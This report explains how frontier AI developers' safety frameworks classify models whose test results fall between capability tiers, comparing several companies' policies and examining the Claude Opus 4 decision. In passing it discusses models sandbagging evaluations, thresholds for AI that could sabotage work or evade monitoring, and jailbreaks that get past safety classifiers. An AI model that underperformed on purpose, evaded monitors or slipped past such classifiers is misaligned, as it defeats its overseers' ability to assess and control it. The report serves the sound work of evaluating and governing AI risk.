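# AI models that fall between the tiers of developers' safety frameworks

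## What capability tiers are and how a model can fall between them

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. Most of these frameworks define capability thresholds, which are abilities that would call for stricter precautions, such as the ability to help a beginner make a biological weapon. The range between one threshold and the next is a tier, and each tier has its own safeguards against misuse of the model, theft of it, or harmful action by the model itself. Developers assess each area of risk, or domain, separately, so the same model can be in a high tier for biology and a low one for cybersecurity.

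Developers sometimes can't tell which tier a model belongs in, though tiered frameworks assume they can. A borderline case is a model whose results do not clearly place it in one tier. Several of the best-known models of 2025 and 2026 were borderline cases in at least one domain.

### The if-then idea

Tiers are based on conditional reasoning, which the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes roughly as follows: if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place, and if Y is not ready, the developer waits. If X is the ability to talk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer may release the model only in a form that would reliably keep even a determined user from getting that advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where terrorists are very unlikely to get them,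 because anyone who has the weights can remove the model's refusals.

People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can agree to the same commitment, which is part of its appeal. Those who think dangerous AI is close expect the safeguards to be needed soon, while those who think it is decades away expect to pay for little more than some testing.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea of these safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September. Its "AI safety levels" were loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its own soon after. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to produce frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*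 (2025) compares twelve published frameworks, nine of which set capability thresholds. The frameworks most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

Legislators then made the practice compulsory. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* lists January 2026 as the date it took effect and January 2027 as the date for New York's equivalent. New York's final text, signed in March 2026, closely tracks California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois followed in July. Developers there will have to provide the state with a framework from January 2028, plus a yearly audit by an independent third party, as *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explains. In Europe, the European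 Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commits its signatories to "measurable" risk tiers that they define in terms of model capabilities. Signing is voluntary, but the code helps companies meet mandatory duties under the EU's AI Act, which will be enforced from August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

California's statute lets each developer set its own thresholds, then requires the developer to follow the framework it wrote. It also forbids materially false statements about compliance, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Unclear wording in a framework can therefore now leave the developer's legal duty unclear.

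### From test to decision

Imagine a new model called Larch. Its developer wants to know whether Larch has reached the upper tier in biology.

A developer starts with a threat model, an account of who could cause harm, what they lack, and what the AI model would supply. Here the actors are a few people with a basic scientific education and no experienced adviser who want to produce a known pathogen. The developer then uses the threat model to write its capability threshold: "The model gives people with basic technical training significant help in making and releasing a known biological weapon." Anthropic and OpenAI have both used similar sentences.

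The threshold describes what certain people could do in a laboratory with the model that they could not do without it. The Carnegie Endowment describes an experiment that would test this directly. It would recruit determined people with moderate funds and no expertise, give half of them the model, and count how many in each half produce and release the weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers use substitutes. One option is to have volunteers carry out harmless laboratory work that resembles the hardest steps. Another is to have a human expert play the part of the AI in a chat with beginners, note where the expert's help matters most, and turn the transcripts into test questions. The most common substitute is a set of questions that a computer can mark. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes questions that cover the process from the first idea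 through to release, including troubleshooting laboratory work.

Before testing, the developer picks a score that will count as a sign that the model may have reached the threshold. OpenAI calls this score an indicative threshold. Larch's developer chooses 70% on a set of troubleshooting questions, and Larch scores 78%.

How much that 78% means depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. A model that refuses half the questions, or lacks tools a real attacker would give it, will look weaker than it is. OpenAI therefore tests versions that almost never refuse, at their most capable settings, and still treats the result as a lower bound on what users may later get the model to do. But Anthropic (2026), reviewing the first year of its policy in October 2024, reported that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason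 step by step before answering, though it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. Scores can also be too high if a model has met similar questions in training and is reciting the answers.

Larch's developer next asks virologists to question the model, and they find its advice mostly good but occasionally wrong in ways a beginner would miss. The developer also pays for a small laboratory trial, in which 6 of 20 beginners with Larch finish a harmless exercise, compared with 4 of 20 without it. A committee then reviews all the evidence. At OpenAI, this committee is the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, which can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that the question needs more research. Test scores inform the conclusion, but the framework calls for "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, and senior management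 makes the final decision.

If the developer finds that Larch has crossed the threshold, it has to choose safeguards and satisfy itself that they work. It might train the model to refuse certain requests, run a second system that monitors conversations for signs of weapons work, limit some functions to vetted customers, and guard the weights more closely. Deciding whether the remaining risk is low enough for release is another judgement, with its own tests and uncertainty.

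### Ruling out and ruling in

The committee does not have enough evidence to decide whether Larch crossed the threshold. Larch has a high score on an easy test, a mixed report from experts, and a trial in which two extra people succeeded. These results do not settle the question either way because each sort of test is limited in what it can prove.

Developers design their quick tests to be easier than the real task. Anyone who could coach a novice through making a weapon should be able to answer a test's troubleshooting questions. If a model fails them after a serious attempt to draw out its best performance, it almost certainly can't do the coaching, and the developer can rule the ability out. A pass proves much less, because a student with a good memory may also pass and still be useless in the lab. To rule the ability in, the developer would need a test about as hard as carrying out the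 threat itself, so that success on the test implied success in the real world. Such tests are slow, expensive or unethical.

A model falls between tiers when it does too well on the easy tests for them to rule out a dangerous ability, but nobody has shown that it has that ability. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not "rule out" a top-tier ability in one of its models. This meant that OpenAI could no longer show the model was below the threshold, but had not found that it was above it.

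Models enter this region as they improve, and some stay there for a long time. Anthropic (2026) called it a "zone of ambiguity" when explaining why it had rewritten its policy that February. Its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. It had supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish. This delay seems to me the hardest problem in the scheme to solve, because more thorough tests tend to be slower.

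Developers can leave a safety buffer, so that stricter safeguards begin when tests suggest a model is near the ability, not only once it clearly has it. To do this, they need some estimate of how far the model is from the ability. In the same October 2024 review, Anthropic conceded that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin its policy mentioned, because its methods could not predict a model's progress with that much confidence.

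### Four ways to fall between tiers

In the example of Larch, the evidence doesn't settle whether the model would help a real group of amateurs, because every result is compatible with either answer. More evidence of the same kind won't change that, but a bigger laboratory trial might, if its results come in time to matter.

Sometimes individual test results are clear but conflict with each other. Suppose a model solves nearly every hacking puzzle, scoring well above the indicative threshold, but fails every attempt to break into a simulated company network. Only the first result supports placing the model in the upper tier. Unless the framework ranks the tests, the committee has to choose which result to rely on after seeing the scores. Results can also conflict across domains that share a threshold. OpenAI's 2025 framework puts biological and chemical weapons in a single category and uses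 the biology tests as the indicator for both, which at least settles in advance how to classify a model that is strong in biology and weak in chemistry.

A third model, Alder, has an ability that no tier describes. It is mediocre at biology, and all its scores are well below the threshold. But it is extremely good at persuasion, and testers find that it can talk a supplier's staff into skipping their checks on a restricted order. The biology threshold concerns scientific help. Some companies' frameworks include persuasion as a domain and others don't, and OpenAI removed it from its own in 2025. Alder's developer may have measured everything correctly and still have no tier for the combination of abilities that worries it. Further testing would only confirm the problem, so somebody has to write a new threshold or decide that an existing one covers the case.

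A score can also be too close to a cut-off to call. Hazel gets 71 out of 100 on a test with an indicative threshold of 70, and on a second run it gets 68. With so few questions, luck alone can easily move a score by four or five points. The remedy is to ask more questions, repeat the test, and decide beforehand how to treat a result within the margin of error. This only settles which side of the cut-off the score is on, not whether 70 was the right number to represent an ability in the world.

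### What each mistake costs

A developer that puts a borderline model in too low a tier releases it with too few safeguards against severe harms. OpenAI's framework concerns events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's law sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from one incident.

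Placing a model in too high a tier also harms people, though the harm is harder to see. The knowledge that helps someone grow a pathogen also helps someone develop a vaccine, and a company's security staff look for the same software flaws as the people attacking it. A filter strict enough to stop attackers will also stop some defenders. The European code accounts for this by encouraging methods that reduce biological risk "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and OpenAI's committee is supposed to recommend measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

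When a developer can't rule out that a model has a dangerous ability, it can apply the stricter safeguards anyway, because missing such an ability could be catastrophic, while unnecessary safeguards are usually an inconvenience. Under this precautionary treatment, the model gets a tier's safeguards without any finding that it belongs in that tier. Anthropic took this approach when its models came close to its thresholds, and it judged the burden on the company reasonable. It had also hoped its thresholds would create wider agreement about risk, but that mostly didn't happen, though some other companies did adopt similar filters against biological weapons. A company that says it is unsure whether its model is dangerous has a weak case for asking its competitors, or a government, to act. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar dilemma for legislators, who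 risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait.

Precaution also becomes more disruptive at higher tiers. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development when a model reaches the top tier, until it has specified adequate safeguards, so misplacing a harmless model there could stop work on it. No company can currently put in place some of the protections that the highest tiers might need. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that securing model weights against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

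## What the published frameworks say about unclear results

When tests can neither confirm nor rule out a dangerous ability, most developers' frameworks leave the decision to senior staff and give them little guidance. OpenAI's and Anthropic's main frameworks contain no general rule for such cases. The closest thing to one is a sentence in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document it published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements.

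The frameworks change often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, its fifth version that year. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and the second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* both date from April. OpenAI's main text is still the Preparedness Framework of April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI promised to "evolve" it in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that a rewrite was under way. In late September, OpenAI was still working on rules for approving large training runs, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The table's entries for xAI and Microsoft describe their 2025 texts, which METR included in its comparison.

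| Developer and date of text | Levels | Words or scores | Who decides | If evidence is inconclusive | Domains | Safeguards at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Two: High and Critical | Words; scores are "indicative" | CEO or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | "Deep dive research"; no rule if that fails to settle it | Separate | Unspecified; "halt further development" until they exist |
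| Anthropic, July 2026 | Four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI, one for automated research | Words, with some figures for automated research | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | No rule | Separate, then an overall assessment | Plans and a "strong argument" for safety; no fixed list |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Critical levels in every domain, lower Tracked levels in two | Words; alert thresholds may use scores | Internal governance bodies | Experts assess how close the model is; no rule if they cannot tell | Separate | Recommended security levels; the rest can wait until a model gets there |
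| Meta, April 2026 | Three: critical, high, "moderate or lower" | Words | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | They may "request further testing or information" | Separate | A table of measures for critical risks |
| xAI, August 2025 | No tiers; a pass mark for each risk | Scores | "Risk owners" | No rule for scores near the pass mark | Separate | No top tier |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Four: low, medium, high, critical | Words | Executive officers or their delegates | A deeper assessment follows a first screening | Separate | No fixed list; a pause if Microsoft cannot reduce the risk enough |

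### When the evidence is inconclusive

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can ask for "deep dive research" if it needs more evidence, such as a laboratory study or questioning by experts. OpenAI does not state what the group should conclude if that research is also inconclusive. If the scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the group "may conclude" that the model lacks the ability. OpenAI makes no equivalent statement about scores above the thresholds, so a high score prompts discussion but does not settle whether the model has the ability.

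Other passages favour caution. OpenAI promises to "start to work on safeguards" when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, before any formal finding, though this is a weaker promise than having the safeguards ready. If a model underperforms in tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, OpenAI proposes either to find a way of testing that overcomes the problem or to assume "a conservative upper bound" on what the model can do.

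OpenAI makes no such allowance for ordinary uncertainty. It treats every test result as a lower bound, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, objects that these tests are meant to find an upper bound. A developer could estimate one by adding a safety buffer to the score to cover capabilities that better elicitation might reveal. Without a buffer, a committee with a score of 68 against a threshold of 70 knows that users may get more out of the model than testers did, but has no guidance on how much more to assume.

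Anthropic has mostly given up naming decisive tests in advance, saying it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Instead, its staff write a Risk Report every three to six months, in which Anthropic must discuss whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds. The policy sets no default conclusion for cases where Anthropic can't form a belief. An earlier version, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from the thresholds, so inconclusive evidence counted against the model.

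Some of Anthropic's current thresholds allow for doubt. An AI system with enough access and independence meets the threshold for misaligned AI if it is "plausible" that the system could commit sabotage that substantially raises the odds of a later catastrophe, even if nobody has shown that it could. The thresholds for chemical and biological weapons instead require that the AI can "significantly help" people with basic training or can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Evidence of the same strength could therefore be enough to show that a model meets the sabotage threshold but too weak to settle whether it meets a biological one.

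Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds, which are meant to flag that a model may reach a Critical Capability Level before its next full assessment. When a model sets off an alert, Google assesses how close it is to that level and draws up a response plan. If the model still seems "distant" from the level and the risks look acceptable, the plan may simply be to reset the alert. Google may release a model if the assessment indicates that it has reached no Critical Capability Level, and must consider safeguards if the assessment indicates that it has. Neither rule covers an inconclusive assessment, and Google concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

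Meta chooses its tests according to what a model can do, rather than using a fixed set. Its two responsible officers assign a level after looking at the model without its safeguards and "with maximum elicitation in mind", which should move doubtful cases to a higher level. When they later decide on release, they can ask for more testing, require more safeguards, or approve it.

Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have the most freedom when the evidence is unclear, and they are also responsible for getting models released. OpenAI's leadership can act without the Safety Advisory Group, which cannot "filibuster", although the board may reverse leadership's decision. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer need explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, only if their case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies'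 models already pose. Neither framework requires extra approval just because the evidence is weak.

### Thresholds in words and thresholds in numbers

A threshold defined in words can be unclear even when the test evidence is excellent. OpenAI's High threshold in biology requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices that enables them to create a known threat. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* asks whether this means 0.01% of novices or all of them. In the small trial of Larch, the imaginary model described earlier, the success rate was ten percentage points higher with the model's help. A much larger trial could establish that the gain was real, but the committee would still have to decide whether ten points is "meaningful".

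Anthropic has put figures into its threshold for automated research. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, compared with both the rate Anthropic would have expected and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much. Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years would have. If a normal year multiplies a model's effective scale by nine, through more computing power and better algorithms, a doubled year multiplies it by 81.

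These figures leave less to dispute, but someone still has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI. Anthropic changed the definition in April 2026 and again in July, and it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

xAI chose plain pass marks. Under its August 2025 framework, it may deploy a system that answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The system must also lie in fewer than half of the cases on a test called MASK, which puts models under pressure to contradict what they believe. A system that lied 49% of the time would pass. But anyone who had the questions could run the test and get an answer, which nobody can do with "meaningful".

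xAI's biology pass mark also measures refusals rather than capability. OpenAI and Meta test versions that rarely refuse or have no safeguards yet, to find out what a model could do without safeguards. xAI counts how often the finished system answers when it shouldn't. Suppose its next model is far more capable in pathogen biology but refuses exactly as often. Its score would stay the same, even though anyone who got past the refusals would gain much more. A low score is good evidence that the refusals work on those questions, but it doesn't show which tier the model belongs in.

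Numerical limits don't eliminate borderline cases either. If a system answers eight of 200 restricted questions, its score is 4%, which is under xAI's limit of 5%. But with a sample that small, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 8%. xAI's framework doesn't specify whether that whole range must be under the limit or only the score.

### What OpenAI lost with Low and Medium

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI dropped the lower two in April 2025 because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* described the remaining levels as "two clear thresholds that map to specific operational commitments".

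That reasoning is hard to fault as far as it goes. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, concedes that every model would be at least Low, that people accepted the release of Medium models, and that any good model would be Medium by then. With fewer thresholds, the company also no longer has to spend time deciding whether a borderline model is Low or Medium when the answer would change nothing.

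The commentary expresses regret over the loss of the four-level scale, which its author had used to compare models, from no danger at all up to a level at which training should stop. When a model's rating rose from Low to Medium, outsiders could tell that it was getting closer to High. Now a model below High is reported only as not having reached it, whether it knows almost no biology or fell just short. OpenAI still publishes test results for its major releases, but readers have to work out for themselves how close a model is to High.

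A year later, Google did the opposite and added Tracked Capability Levels below its Critical ones, to cover "significant risks" that appear earlier. OpenAI's objection doesn't apply to these levels, because a model that reaches one must go through a proportionate version of the process for assessing and reducing risk. Google has defined them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for AI research and misalignment, but not for cybersecurity or manipulation. Each level also adds another threshold where a model's results can be borderline.

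### Safeguards at the top

A developer that is unsure whether a model has reached the top tier also needs to know what that tier would require. When OpenAI wrote its 2025 framework, it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update the text "before reaching such a level with any model". On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had not yet published the update, so the existing rule still required it to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, but did not describe what would make them adequate.

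Anthropic stopped writing lists of controls for future models because it found them "overly rigid". It now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. For automated research, it recommends protections that would make even teams backed by leading states unlikely to steal a model or reliably get around its refusals. These protections would also stop a chief executive from evading the company's internal rules on use. Anthropic's own plans include ambitious security research, detailed logs of AI development, and Risk Reports that at least one outside expert reviews.

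Crossing a threshold in Anthropic's framework no longer triggers a preset package of safeguards, so a doubtful classification matters less than it used to. The classification still matters at the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has a model above that threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

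Google recommends a security level for each capability level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the April changes, explains that the standard for misuse risks now covers insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. But Google may judge weaker security adequate if it matches what other companies apply to similar models.

Meta promised in its first framework that "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical level and the company could not reduce the risk. The matching sentence in the second version refers only to a table of measures. That edit alone doesn't show that Meta has abandoned the idea of stopping.

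### The European safety margin

Under the European code of practice, a company should apply a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the margin provision, and Meta declined to sign.

The margin has to be appropriate to the risk and allow for several sources of error. A model may improve after its assessment. The assessment may also be wrong, particularly if testers failed to bring out the model's full ability or if similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past. Safeguards may fail when someone gets around them, switches them off or undermines them. The code doesn't set a size for the margin, so each company has to choose and justify its own.

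Hazel, the imaginary model, scored 71 and then 68 against an indicative threshold of 70. Its developer might allow five points for weak elicitation and five more for improvement before the next test, and so apply the stricter safeguards from a score of 60. Hazel would then get them on either score. If a model scored 61 and then 59, it would again be unclear whether the safeguards should apply, but a wrong decision would be less dangerous because the model would be about ten points below the indicative threshold.

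In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI commits to using "appropriate safety margins". As an example, it says that when it was "unable to rule out that a new threshold had been reached", it has treated models as having crossed the threshold "out of an abundance of caution", even without direct evidence. This precautionary treatment would resolve many borderline cases, but OpenAI describes only its past conduct. It doesn't promise to do the same again or explain how strong the evidence must be before it can rule a threshold out.

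### One model, two lists

The code requires signatories to assess risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for AI self-improvement and only some of these risks, so OpenAI wrote a second list. OpenAI kept the framework, which it called "the foundation" of its approach when it announced the new document (OpenAI, 2026).

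| Area | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | High, Critical | Tiers 1 to 3, within a wider category that includes nuclear and radiological weapons |
| Cybersecurity | High, Critical | Tiers 1 to 3 |
| AI self-improvement | High, Critical | No list of its own; part of loss of control |
| Loss of control | No threshold of its own | Tiers 1 to 3, mostly "exploratory" |
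| Manipulation | Outside the framework since 2025 | A heading, but no tiers |

The lists agree closely on biology, where Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the wording of High and Critical. They are nearly as close on cybersecurity, though Tier 2 adds that the model gives a substantial boost to "small organizations". Tier 1 covers everything below Tier 2, so less capable models have a label again, but without the old distinction between Low and Medium.

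A model can be rated differently for loss of control on the two lists. On the older list, a model reaches High in self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. On the newer list, a Tier 2 model is roughly equal to an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade monitoring. A model that is excellent at engineering but bad at hiding its actions would therefore be High on the older list and arguably below Tier 2 on the newer one. A mediocre engineering model that hides its actions very well doesn't fit Tier 1, which describes deception only in "narrow, highly prompted scenarios", and it lacks the expertise described in Tier 2. OpenAI does not explain whether a model must have both abilities to reach Tier 2.

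Manipulation has no tiers. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The code OpenAI signed allows companies to replace tiers with other criteria for some risks, but not for manipulation, so OpenAI's position seems hard to reconcile with it. Alder, the imaginary model whose persuasive skill was the main worry, would have no tier on either list.

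The code also requires at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Astra is designated Critical in cybersecurity, and the Critical threshold has almost the same wording as Tier 3, the highest tier on the May list. OpenAI would apparently need to write a fourth tier.

The newer list also covers much smaller disasters than the older one, down to the size set in California's law. OpenAI names the newer document as its official framework under that law. The newer document bars deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable, but its tiers and safeguards section do not include the older document's instruction to halt development at the top level. OpenAI's strictest promise about borderline models near that level is therefore in the older document, which it did not designate for California.

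## Claude Opus 4: stricter safeguards without proof that the threshold was crossed

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used on any earlier model, although it had not determined that Opus 4 needed them. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which reports the model's test results, the company could not "clearly rule out" that Opus 4 would give amateurs significant help with weapons of mass destruction. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released with it, kept the ordinary safeguards.

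Anthropic's policy at the time contained something that most current frameworks lack: a rule for what to do when the evidence is inconclusive.

### The rule in force in 2025

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), each AI Safety Level (ASL) was a set of safeguards against misuse of a model and theft of its weights. At ASL-2, the default, Anthropic trained a model to refuse dangerous requests and protected its weights from opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 required safeguards that could withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the weights from most attackers outside government, such as criminal gangs and terrorist groups.

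A model needed ASL-3 if it could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic judged this against what the same people could achieve with online resources from 2023, assuming they had funding and up to a year.

To keep a model at ASL-2, Anthropic had to make a case that the model was sufficiently far below this threshold. It had to identify the likely routes to serious harm and produce strong test evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. It also had to show that testers with a realistic attacker's resources could not draw those skills out of a version without safety training, and to forecast how far results might improve before the next round of tests. If Anthropic could not make this case, its policy was to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

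Anthropic described the Opus 4 decision as more voluntary than this rule implies. The public announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, says the company's policy "allows" it to use a higher standard even when it is not sure the model needs one. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a longer report on the safeguards, adds that Anthropic had chosen this course after launching its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, partly to practice using the new measures. But once Anthropic could not make its case for ASL-2 after the tests, the policy required ASL-3.

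The difference affects when Anthropic could remove the safeguards. In the announcement, Anthropic said it might remove them if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. The policy required the model to be sufficiently far below the threshold, so being just below it would not be enough.

### What the biology tests found

The most direct evidence came from a trial in which groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic, out of seven companies, with a trial of this kind.

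The internet-only group scored 25% (±13 points) on average, compared with 42% for the group with Sonnet 4 and 63% (±13 points) for the group with Opus 4. Opus 4 had therefore multiplied the average score by 2.53. Anthropic had judged that a multiple of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a multiple of 5 would add significant risk. Every participant still made critical mistakes.

| Test | Anthropic's cut-off | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
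|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8×; significant added risk from 5× | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Two long virology tasks done by the model alone | Ruled out below 50%; ruled in above 80% | 83% and 72% | 55% and 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | 22.1%, the average expert's score | Above | Above |
| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
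| Four sets of laboratory-skill questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three | Nearing human level |
| Designing DNA that evades suppliers' screening | One complete, workable design | None | None |

Read literally, these results contradict each other. Opus 4's multiple of 2.53 in the planning trial was below 2.8, which should have counted towards ruling the ability out, but the model scored above 80% on one of the virology tasks, which should have counted towards ruling it in. Anthropic accepted neither result at face value. It considered 2.53 too close to 2.8 to rule the ability out, which was sensible with groups this small. If the internet-only group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the multiple would have been above 2.8.

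The planning trial also had little chance of showing that a model had the ability. Perfect plans would have scored only four times as much as the internet-only group's, so no model could have reached five times that group's score. *Claude 4 You*, a commentary on the release, quotes this objection and a reply, apparently from Anthropic, that the company uses several measures and knows this one is "a bit weird in the way it caps out". Anthropic's alternative criterion was a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which was also out of reach if it meant a gain of 80 percentage points.

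The other evidence was also inconclusive. Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts on the virology questions with images, so Opus 4 passing too revealed little. Anthropic considered the scores on the weapons questions unreliable because people had marked the answers by hand. Deloitte's specialists, who questioned the models for three days, thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at certain steps towards a weapon, but it kept making errors that would have caused many attackers to fail.

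Sonnet 4 was a harder case than Anthropic's conclusion suggests. Both of its virology scores fell between 50% and 80%, a range that was supposed to prompt further evaluation, and Anthropic had run the planning trial on an earlier version that was probably weaker than the one it released. The company planned more work but didn't expect it to change the result. Its policy set out how to treat a model it had doubts about, but didn't specify how much doubt was enough to require that treatment. Anthropic had once required a sixfold safety buffer, but replaced it in 2024 with informal forecasts.

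### The safeguards, and how Anthropic excluded the next level

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that scan conversations with Opus 4 as they happen and block a narrow range of dangerous material. Anthropic built them to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's defences. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also includes chemical, nuclear and radiological ones.

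Slower monitoring systems looked for misuse that the classifiers had missed. Anthropic paid outsiders to report jailbreaks, hired firms to watch for them on public forums and black markets, and planned to retrain the classifiers within days or weeks of finding one. Vetted organisations doing legitimate scientific work could get exemptions.

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. Employees who needed access to the weights had to get a second person's approval each time, and their computers would run only approved software. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are so large, this limit means a thief would need a long time to copy them, giving security staff a chance to notice.

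These measures were not meant to stop government hackers or sophisticated insiders. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, dates the announcement to 22 May. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had amended its policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard, not just those working for a state, in what it called a minor revision. Anthropic's rule for doubtful cases required it to meet ASL-3, but it could still change what ASL-3 required.

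The policy also required Anthropic to check that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, the level for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. One outside expert spent two days testing whether the model could help specialists devise new biological threats, and found it about as capable as Sonnet 3.7. Opus 4 averaged 45% on a set of questions about unusual biological engineering, compared with 41% for Sonnet 3.7. The models scored clearly below Anthropic's level of concern on four of six computational biology tasks.

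This evidence is weaker than Anthropic's confident conclusion suggests, because much of it shows only that Opus 4 resembled its predecessor. Anthropic warned that models can cross an important threshold unnoticed when each improves only slightly on the last, so it did not treat the engineering questions as a strong reason to exclude ASL-4. The two levels also carried different stakes for Anthropic, which had ASL-3 safeguards ready but had not yet written the ASL-4 safeguards for weapons. If it had been unable to rule out ASL-4, it would have had to meet a standard that did not exist.

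### Waiting for the doubt to end

The 2025 rule put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to keep the weaker safeguards. Anthropic could therefore apply stricter safeguards to Opus 4 without waiting years for a study that might show the model was dangerous.

Under the rule, there was no good way to settle the question afterwards. Anthropic had expected that there might be "a substantial period" in which models were not demonstrably close to the threshold but it still could not rule out the risk. Better evidence would have to come from laboratories. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people tried basic laboratory procedures. Access to a model gave no measurable advantage, but even participants without it did surprisingly well, which suggested that a lack of practical experience might be less of an obstacle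 than many experts assumed. Anthropic was by then co-sponsoring a much larger study.

This was probably the trial reported the following February in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through tasks that resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Half had internet access, and the rest also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that block dangerous answers.

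Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. So few people finished that the models could have cut the success rate to a quarter or raised it 2.6 times. But people with the models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

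Models help much more with work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

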